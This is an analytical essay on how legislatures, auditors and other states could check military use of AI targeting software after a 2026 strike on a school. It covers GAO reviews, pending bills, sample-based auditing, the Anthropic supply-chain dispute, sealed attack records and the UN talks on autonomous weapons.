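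In September, Representative Thomas Massie introduced an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that connects the strike to Hegseth's cuts and his removal of senior military lawyers. The cuts are well documented, but they are consistent with both indifference to civilian deaths and a sincere, mistaken belief that the teams slowed the armed forces down without protecting anybody. Evidence that someone had warned Hegseth about old target entries would make the second explanation much harder to believe.

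A photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is right, investigators should find out whether the second missile was already in the air when the first one hit, and whether anyone saw the first impact in time to stop the second strike. The answers could change the legal assessment of the second strike without changing that of the first.

The Pentagon's investigators have interviewed participants and are much better placed than the public to tell a mistake from recklessness. They could find out whether anyone in targeting had read the 2019 remarks, what the intelligence on the senior commander contained, and whether reviewers opened recent images for other targets that week. The public evidence supports a finding that American forces failed to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't show whether any particular person suspected the building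 was a school. A message from a reviewer asking about the football pitch could settle that.

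## What auditors and legislators can obtain and understand

The Pentagon's investigators could at least ask who approved the strike on the school and what those people had seen. For some earlier strikes, it may be impossible to establish even whether AI was involved. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part. If that was true, even a legislator with full access to the files couldn't have found out. One extra field in each strike's record would have preserved this information, so the use of AI was monitorable in principle but not in practice.

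Legislators don't always want detailed information, either. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they didn't clearly understand how the military was using AI against Iran. The chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that." He had a point, since a committee that oversees a budget of around a trillion dollars can't study software settings, which is partly why legislatures employ auditors.

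### The audit office's review of ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines on "responsible AI". These are six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight across the department and "real-time monitoring", among other things. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, GAO picked 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building and surveyed an official from each. Some of the ten find targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The officials gave these answers:

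- Most said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use.

The six who had found risks are arguably reassuring, because a team that looks for risks in a targeting tool should find some. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have decided on monitoring yet, but monitoring usually depends on what the software stores, which is much easier to settle during design than afterwards.

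GAO surveyed the people who were building the systems. A survey like this can reveal that an official doesn't know something, but an auditor would have to check the logs to find out whether an official who answered "yes" was right.

The review also found that the Pentagon has few people to promote its guidelines. In February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

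GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed to both, but it hadn't carried out either by 22 October. Neither change would give Congress the record of any strike.

GAO can't compel a department to follow its advice. It has asked Congress to order the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, including one to identify who belongs to the Pentagon's AI workforce. According to GAO's published follow-up, the Pentagon partly agreed with that recommendation and in August 2024 sent a plan for carrying it out, but had supplied nothing further by September 2025.

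### Who still counts civilian harm

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how the department had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other work, a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm. The platform's loss of funding probably matters most for oversight of AI, because without good data on which strikes harmed civilians, nobody can tell whether strikes planned with AI do so more often than others.

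The law still requires the Pentagon to run a centre for civilian protection. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the administration had tried to close the centre but needed Congress to repeal the requirement. The law has kept the centre open, but the wider programme has still lost people and money.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the same subject in September. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can't pass laws or force anyone to testify. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wanted to know to what extent the Pentagon collects data on its thousands of strikes and verifies that they hit their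 intended targets.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, and that complex systems can be hard to audit afterwards. This is a good reason to keep the exact inputs, because an investigator who reruns a model on a slightly different version of a satellite image may get a different answer and learn nothing about the strike.

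Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International made the most practical proposal. Section 1057 of an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, and she wants the report to include whether AI was involved in each incident. This would prevent another answer like the one about Iraq. But every American combatant command now has Maven, so the answer may soon be "yes" for nearly every strike. The report would be more useful if it also described what the AI did, such as finding the target, ranking it or drafting the legal justification.

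### What the law requires and what the bills would add

Congress sets most military policy in a yearly defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team that will develop a common way of assessing AI models. It also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it grants a waiver under its directive on autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires commands to keep records of decisions made with software like Maven, and the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

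Several senators have proposed more. The table is based mainly on a comparison in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), with dates and some details from MeriTalk.

| Proposal | What it would add on records | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| HALO Act (Senator Schiff, June) | Records of decision-making and target selection for review after an engagement; a repository of incidents and system failures | Covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI |
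| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Senator Gillibrand, June) | Documentation and audit mechanisms for "high-consequence" uses | Lets the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some uses on security grounds |
| AI Guardrails Act (Senator Slotkin, March) | No general duty to keep records; mainly bans three uses of AI | Lets the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing |
| Senate version of the fiscal 2027 act | A repository of failures of autonomous weapons and military AI | Records failures, not ordinary decisions |
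| House version of the fiscal 2027 act | A programme for reporting AI incidents; a revised directive that must deal with auditability and traceability | Leaves the details to the Pentagon |

The HALO (Human Authority in Lethal Operations) Act has the strongest duty to keep records, but it might not cover a strike like the one in Minab. A Tomahawk missile that flies to coordinates people chose may not count as a weapon that uses AI, even if AI put the target on the list. The House version of the 2027 act covers such cases better because it would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls the extension a "big change".

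The usefulness of a duty to keep records also depends on what the records must contain. According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what information is needed to reconstruct a decision. A command could comply by storing only a name, a time and the word "approved", which is far too little to reconstruct the decision.

The Senate's repository has a different problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. If Palantir is right that Maven did what its contract required, the software didn't fail in Minab, and an official could leave the strike out of the repository. It would be safer to require an entry whenever a strike that used AI kills civilians, whether or not anyone blames the software.

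The waiver in the AI Guardrails Act would let the defence secretary permit an autonomous weapon to kill without the usual human judgement, but only if its error rate were no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. Like Heller's test for autonomous weapons, this would require records of human errors as well as the weapon's. The Senate's 2027 version includes the same three bans (on AI launching nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance and autonomous killing) but drops the waiver.

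HALO would also protect people who report misuse of AI and let them report anonymously. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the Lantos Commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments. Most of what the public knows about Minab came from such sources, so these protections might reveal more than the repositories.

None of this is law yet. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) dates from July, and in mid-November Congress still had to agree on a single version of the 2027 act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over money and Iran. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected Congress to settle the act at the same time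 as the defence budget. The separate bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

### A law modelled on covert action

Ashley Deeks, who described the "double black box", wants more than amendments to the yearly act. She proposes a framework statute modelled on the law for covert action, duties to report to Congress, and a joint committee with permanent staff.

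American law requires the president to issue a written finding before the CIA takes covert action to influence events abroad. The finding must state that the operation supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. It can't approve something that has already happened. The president must then inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or only eight senior members in extraordinary cases.

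A similar law for AI could require a senior official to sign a statement of purpose before a high-risk use begins and show it to a few cleared legislators. The statement would then have a reliable date and an outside reader, which most published principles on military AI don't provide for. But an official could still write something as vague as "supports force protection", so the law would also have to require a purpose specific enough that some uses would contradict it.

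Presidents don't sign many findings, whereas American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. No official could sign a meaningful statement for each target, and no committee could read them all. The signature would have to cover a kind of AI use, such as nominating buildings as targets in a given campaign, and somebody else would have to check how officers handled individual targets.

Congress does not always receive the reports it requires on time. Early in 2026 it gave the Pentagon's weapons-testing office 60 days to explain how a reorganisation had affected its work. The office still hadn't submitted the report in May, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The reorganisation had removed the office's senior deputies, so it may have lacked the staff to write the report.

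Permanent staff would preserve expertise when members leave Congress, a problem that the November elections made worse. Several subcommittee chairs won't return, including Don Bacon, who leads the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff who stayed for ten years could learn how targeting software works and remember what officials had promised. But specialists can also become too attached to the technology they oversee. From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a joint committee on atomic energy with expert staff and real authority, and it became one of the strongest promoters of nuclear power. A joint committee on AI would need some members who are skeptical of AI.

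### Suppliers as witnesses

One of the more specific official statements about AI in the war with Iran came from a lawsuit. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief gave a sworn declaration in a case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He stated that a government version of its chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The declaration gives legislators the name of a model, a period and a number of targets to ask about, though it doesn't reveal whether Grok ranked targets or summarised emails.

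Suppliers could tell overseers much more. A company may know what its contract allows, how its model performed in tests, what a customer asked it to change and sometimes which requests the model refused. But it may also have reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting trade secrets or hoping for another contract. Objecting in public can also hurt a supplier, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

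The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. The designation lets the government stop its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results:

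- In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court held that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, by two votes to one.

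Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington didn't dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the second law requires only a reasonable finding of risk, whatever the developer intends. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

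Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The court gave weight to an incident in which Claude wouldn't answer questions from an agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon that a possible operation would break the company's terms of use. Anthropic's objection to an operation thus became part of the case for excluding the company. This matters for oversight because an executive at another firm who learns that officers are misusing its software now has a reason to say nothing.

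Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing, covered in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. They also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it, and took this as a sign that the reasons came afterwards.

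The Pentagon's worry has some basis. A model that stops cooperating mid-operation could get people killed, and voters didn't elect Anthropic to decide which operations should go ahead. These are reasons to deny a supplier a veto, but they don't justify stopping it from testifying. Congress could protect companies that answer a committee's questions in a closed session and still leave operational decisions to the military. *3 Things Congress Must Do to Check Military Use of AI*, from the campaign group Common Cause, calls on lawmakers to request documents from AI companies as well as from the Pentagon, though its demands concern surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than targeting software.

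### Reports that AI helps to write

Congress learns much of what it knows about the Pentagon from reports that the law requires, and AI may now be drafting them. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who described loading the papers for a yearly report into an AI tool and getting a draft in five hours. The report would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official said he had told a short-staffed team with a report due to use the Pentagon's AI portal and "do the best you can". Michael's office now also includes the understaffed division for responsible AI.

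Using AI to draft a report faster doesn't necessarily make the report worse. Congress might have received the overdue account of weapons testing on time if somebody had drafted it with AI, and officials wrote plenty of evasive reports without AI. The model may write false sentences, but an official can catch those by checking the draft against the papers. It is harder to notice what the model left out or what nobody uploaded.

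Someone who spends 200 hours on a report also learns things that the finished report doesn't show, such as which office never replied and which figures don't add up, and can answer for the report at a hearing. When a model drafts the report in five hours, perhaps nobody at the Pentagon will know the subject that well. A committee could ask for the list of documents that staff gave the model, and for the name of an official who had checked each figure and could answer questions about it.

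### What 59 records can reveal

No committee could read 13,000 strike records, but it may be able to rely on a random sample. Suppose 5% of a force's decision records are defective, for example because the officer never opened the image or the database entry was years out of date. Each record an auditor picks at random has a 0.95 chance of being sound, so the chance that all *n* records in her sample are sound is 0.95^*n*.

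With 59 records this chance is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. She therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. In general, if a share *p* of the records is defective, she needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*. The last column of the table assumes that she spends three hours on each record.

| Share of records that are defective | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of work |
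|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 87 |
| 5% | 59 | 177 |
| 2% | 149 | 447 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 |

One auditor could read 59 records in about a month, but reading all 13,000 would take her roughly 20 years. The number of records she needs hardly grows with the size of the campaign, from 52 for 240 strikes to 59 for a million.

GAO's ten projects were a small sample. If 5% of the Pentagon's AI projects had a serious fault and GAO had chosen ten at random, it would have had about a 60% chance of choosing none of the faulty ones.

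A random sample can reveal common faults but is likely to miss a particular disaster. If one strike among 13,000 hit a school, a random sample of 59 records would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including it. But if 5% of the thousand or so targets prepared for the first day against Iran had badly outdated entries, an auditor who checked 59 of those targets at random before the war would very probably have found at least one such entry, even if her sample didn't include the school. After a war, auditors should examine every strike that reportedly killed civilians as well as a random sample.

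If she finds one defective record among 59, she also can't tell how common the defect is. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

An auditor may also fail to recognise a defect in a record she reads. If she notices only half of the defective records, a 5% defect rate looks like 2.5% to her, and she must read 119 records instead of 59 to have the same chance of noticing one. Training auditors better could therefore help as much as hiring more of them.

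The calculation is invalid if the force chooses the records. The auditor has to draw them herself from a complete list, and she needs a way to check that the list is complete, such as comparing it with the number of missiles fired. This requires a legal right of access, but a committee or an audit office could easily afford the staff.

### The Dutch parliament and Hawija

Some legislatures have more power over a defence minister than the US Congress. A majority of the Dutch parliament can force a minister out. Congress can remove a defence secretary only by impeachment, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Dutch government must also normally inform parliament before it sends troops abroad to uphold the international legal order.

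These powers did little to help the Dutch parliament find out about one air strike. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside went off, wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister told parliament that, as far as the ministry knew, Dutch strikes had caused no civilian deaths. The newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS revealed the Dutch role in October 2019. An independent commission published its findings in January 2025 and criticised how the ministry had informed parliament.

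In the Hawija case, parliament could have dismissed the minister at any time, but for reasons unrelated to AI, it didn't know it had grounds to. Even with the power to punish a minister, a parliament needs access to records that doesn't depend on the minister's account. Regularly checking a random sample of records would provide some of that access before any scandal.

### What to ask

In the spring, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," as Lyngaas reported. This may well be true of every strike in the war, including the one on the school, but it covers who gave the final approval and leaves out everything that happened before.

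POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from a group that investigates government misconduct, suggests a better method, though it isn't about AI. It goes through the phases of the military's own targeting process and asks whether officials followed them. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, address AI in targeting directly, along with the protections against civilian harm. A legislator who applied the phase-by-phase method to software like Maven might ask:

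1. Before the campaign, how many entries on the target list had nobody confirmed in the past five years?
2. What was the stated purpose of each AI tool, and on what date did somebody write it down?
3. Out of all the software's recommendations, how many did officers reject, and how many had they time to examine?
4. After how many strikes did somebody check whether the target had been what its label claimed?

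Each question calls for a number or a date, which an auditor can later compare with the logs. "We don't know" would also be a useful answer, especially to the last question, because the committee would then know which records to demand next.

The legislators who most wanted answers in 2026 were mostly in the minority, so they could write letters but not issue subpoenas. Democrats won both houses in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Jack Reed, who complained to the Pentagon in September that it was putting the adoption of AI ahead of governance, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee. An administration can fight a subpoena in court for months or years, and logs could be overwritten in that time, so the new chairs might begin by telling the Pentagon to preserve all its records on the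 2026 strikes.

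## Whether other states can check

A committee of Congress can subpoena the Pentagon's logs, but a foreign government cannot. An army is also especially reluctant to let another country's inspectors examine its targeting software, because the two countries may one day be at war. Any check between states therefore has to work without revealing the data and methods that make the software useful.

### Why counting weapons isn't enough

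Arms control has mostly relied on counting things that inspectors can see. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, states gave each other photographs of their types of weapon and details such as the calibre of a tank's main gun. An inspector who visited a base could count the tanks and compare the total with the number the state had declared.

Inspectors could enforce a ban on all armed drones in much the same way, since bomb bays and mountings under the wings are easy to see. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and are unlikely to give them up. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave remotely controlled drones legal, and the same drone can be either, depending on its software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warns that converting one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software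 switch. Armies would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors read the software. Even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

Counting weapons is even less useful for checking AI decision-support systems, because these systems needn't change the weapon. A Tomahawk is the same missile whether Maven or an officer with a paper map proposed the target. An inspector could count every Tomahawk in the American fleet without learning how anyone chose the school in Minab.

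### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann concede that nobody can verify in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards that a human ordered each attack. Their scheme assumes a treaty that requires such an order and an international organisation that checks compliance. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, gives the fullest version, which works like this:

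1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, codes that identify the operator and the commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records events such as the launch of a missile.
2. A device at the control station calculates a digest of the station's record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record, and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
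3. The control station sends the digest and its time to a second glass box on the drone. That box also stores the time of the shot and a digest of the drone's own data.
4. The treaty organisation collects the digests on periodic visits or over a secure link. The army keeps the full records.
5. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack. It may pick the attack at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human.
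6. The organisation recalculates the digest and compares it with the one it already holds. If they match, it examines the record.

Suppose the control station stamped the order at 14:03:07. If the drone fired at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the shot. If the drone fired at 14:03:05, it must have done so without that order. This comparison works only if the station's and the drone's clocks agree to within about a second.

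Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. He and Gubrud say that anyone who stole the digests would get only "strings of gibberish". This is a little optimistic, because each digest comes with a time, and a list of times would reveal when and how often a force attacked. The force could hand the digests over later, but it would then control them for longer.

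If an attack passes this check, the organisation has good evidence that an order came from a registered control station before the shot, that the station and the drone were in contact, and that nobody has changed the record since. It has weaker evidence about who gave the order. Gubrud and Altmann admit that tying a command to a particular person "is difficult", since a colleague could have borrowed that person's key. An army could also stage the recording by having a computer issue the commands while somebody rests his hands on the controls, and the digest would show only that the staged recording had not been altered. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

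The scheme reveals much less about intent. The mistaken, indifferent and murderous officers who approved a strike on the same school would leave identical records, and all three would pass because a human gave each order. The recording of the screen might help. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. If the screen showed only a yellow box and a label, the commander couldn't have met that standard, whatever he intended. But the standard would forbid much of what armies buy Maven for, so few armies are likely to accept it.

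Gubrud and Altmann had drones in mind, not cruise missiles. If a similar rule had covered the strike in Minab, the treaty organisation would probably have recorded the attack as compliant after finding that people had reviewed the target and ordered the launch. The recording starts just before the operator selects a target, so it would not have included the old database entry or the analyst's remarks from 2019. An army could seal the whole target folder in the same way, and the digest would be the same length. Opening the folder to foreigners would be harder, because it may reveal intelligence-gathering methods that can stay sensitive for decades.

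### Inspecting the weapon itself

Other methods examine the weapon before anyone uses it. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) looks for ways to tell whether AI could control a particular function of a machine, such as releasing a drone's weapons.

| Method | What inspectors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
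| Verification zones | The code that releases weapons, and where its instructions come from | Existing weapons may not divide neatly into open and closed parts |
| Hardware inspection | Whether the release system contains a chip made for AI | Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones |
| Hashed code | Whether the software's digest still matches one taken at an earlier inspection | Reveals that the code changed, but not how |
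| Emissions monitoring | Whether the electromagnetic radiation from the electronics still fits a known pattern | Wear, jamming and power lines can also change the pattern |

Verification zones are the most promising of these for protecting secrets. An army keeps most of a drone's software closed, and inspectors assume that the closed part contains AI. They read only the small program that releases the weapons. The drone passes if that program accepts a "fire" command only from a source that inspectors can trace to a human, and fails if it accepts one from the closed part. Mittelsteadt would let some versions accept target coordinates from an AI as long as a human sends the final command. A weapon could therefore pass even if its operator approved whatever the software proposed.

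Hashing suits software that seldom changes. If an army changed its software every few weeks, each new version would produce a new hash, and inspectors would have to return each time to learn whether the army had fixed a fault or added an autonomous mode.

Emissions monitoring would need a sensor that is still only an idea. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used the same principle to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. The false alarm rate would matter as much as the detection rate. If each sensor wrongly reported a change once every 1,000 flight hours, a fleet of 500 drones that each flew ten hours a day would set off about five false alarms daily.

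Mittelsteadt borrows a test of effective verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary. Under this test, a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to stop the violator from benefiting. The Gubrud and Altmann scheme would fail this test in a short war because it involves a delay of months. It might still discourage cheating, which Mittelsteadt counts as a second, more modest goal.

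Investigators can also look for evidence without the army's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests measuring how fast weapons react, judging whether a swarm is too large for human operators, and taking captured drones apart. A drone that can't receive commands probably chose its own target. Kallenborn also treats a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone wasn't autonomous, but Mittelsteadt's point about ordinary processors makes this doubtful for small drones. Encryption and self-destruct mechanisms may also keep investigators from getting evidence from a drone. If a strike was planned with decision-support software, investigators can identify the missile from its fragments, but not the program that recommended the target.

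### Telling each other more

States that refuse inspections may still agree to confidence-building measures, steps meant to make governments less suspicious of each other. Altmann's suggestions include exchanging information about remotely controlled weapons and letting foreign observers watch manoeuvres. He also thinks states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, by lodging the digests with an intermediary both sides trust. If the United States had done this on the day of the Minab strike, it could later have opened its records and proved that nobody had rewritten them since, but it would also have been free to keep them closed.

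Governments could also disclose how they review and test new weapons. At a session of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2026, a British delegate supported states voluntarily sharing how they conduct legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon is lawful. She said this could build international confidence in the standards states apply, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

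Such disclosures are more useful when they are specific. If an army announced that it tests every targeting program on outdated database entries, other states would learn that it knew about the problem, though they couldn't confirm that it ran the tests. If it announced that no drone of a certain type attacks without an operator's order, a captured drone with no receiver would contradict the claim. A promise of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to check against a captured drone.

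### The case against verification

A state could cheat by leaving some weapons out of the scheme. An army might register 200 drones and hide another 20 that have no glass boxes. The treaty organisation can draw random samples only from the digests it holds, so it would never pick an attack by a hidden drone. Unlike a domestic auditor, it couldn't count the missiles fired, so it would have to use craters, witnesses and satellite images to look for attacks that match no digest. Even then it would need to prove whose drone made an attack, and if both sides flew similar models, each could blame the other.

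The number of weapons is also a problem. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, many of which they expected to lose. If inspectors needed five minutes to check the glass box on each of a million drones, 100 of them working full time would take about five months, and many of the drones would be gone by then. Altmann describes a variant for weapons that destroy themselves, in which the drone sends its data back before the attack and the control station stores both digests. This requires far fewer boxes but leaves no separate evidence on the drone.

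Governments also worry about revealing secrets. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the UN expert group adopted its final report that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The Gubrud and Altmann scheme requires neither, but it does require a state to show foreigners what its operators saw, which could reveal how good its cameras are. A state might refuse for that reason or because the recording shows a crime, and other governments couldn't tell which.

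Sceptics can also point to the history of arms control. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by how compliance is checked. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

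*Trust but Quantify*, a companion study by Wan, Miars and colleagues using the same database, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The nuclear treaty START I scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The Convention's low score suggests that military AI would also be hard to verify, because biological research and AI both have many civilian uses and leave few objects to count. The study concludes that treaties between many states have weaker verification than those between two, but the nuclear deal with Iran (48.82) and the Open Skies Treaty (36.47) both had several parties and scored well.

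The broad pattern in the scores is more believable than the exact numbers. Both studies came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 whose participants included graduate students, and the scores depend on weights the researchers chose. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, although it lets observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time.

States can follow rules even when verification is weak. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But those weapons offer little military advantage, and victims' wounds can reveal their use. A faster targeting system offers a large advantage, and inspectors can't tell from a crater whether one was used.

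### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

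The *Rolling text* (2025), the December working draft of the GGE on LAWS (the experts' group on lethal autonomous weapon systems), didn't mention traceability or require states to keep records of attacks. It did require them to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict. This might have encouraged armies to keep some records, since they can't investigate much without them. But the mechanisms were internal, so other states had no part in them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore language on traceability and explainability.

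"Traceable" was back in the draft when the experts began their last session on 31 August. Mexico and Peru supported it. The British delegate said the word usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, rather than finding an accountable person, and suggested using only "explainable". The day before the session was due to end, Peru still listed traceability among the draft's achievements, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had equal standing, according to another United Nations transcript.

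The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but doesn't say who asked for this deletion. The chair had also shortened a paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, to avoid "interfering in internal matters", according to a United Nations transcript. Ukraine had argued that the duty to investigate isn't purely an internal matter.

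The experts also decided to define autonomous weapons by what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for, as the chair recorded shortly before the report's adoption. This prevents a state from escaping the rules by announcing a harmless purpose. A drone with an autonomous mode counts even if nobody ever switches that mode on, and inspectors would have to find the mode in the software. Decision-support systems like Maven fall outside the definition as long as a person intervenes before the attack.

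The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations failed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

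So no text the experts have agreed on requires traceability or records of attacks. The group could bring these requirements back by 2028, but any state that objects can block them again.

Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). States did this in 2007, when those frustrated with the same convention began separate talks on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and decisions by vote. As Wan and colleagues recount, 111 states signed the resulting ban. Similar talks on autonomous weapons could produce a treaty that requires sealed records from the start, because no single government could veto the requirement. But the United States, Russia and China never signed the ban on cluster munitions, and a treaty can't oblige a state that stays out to open its records.
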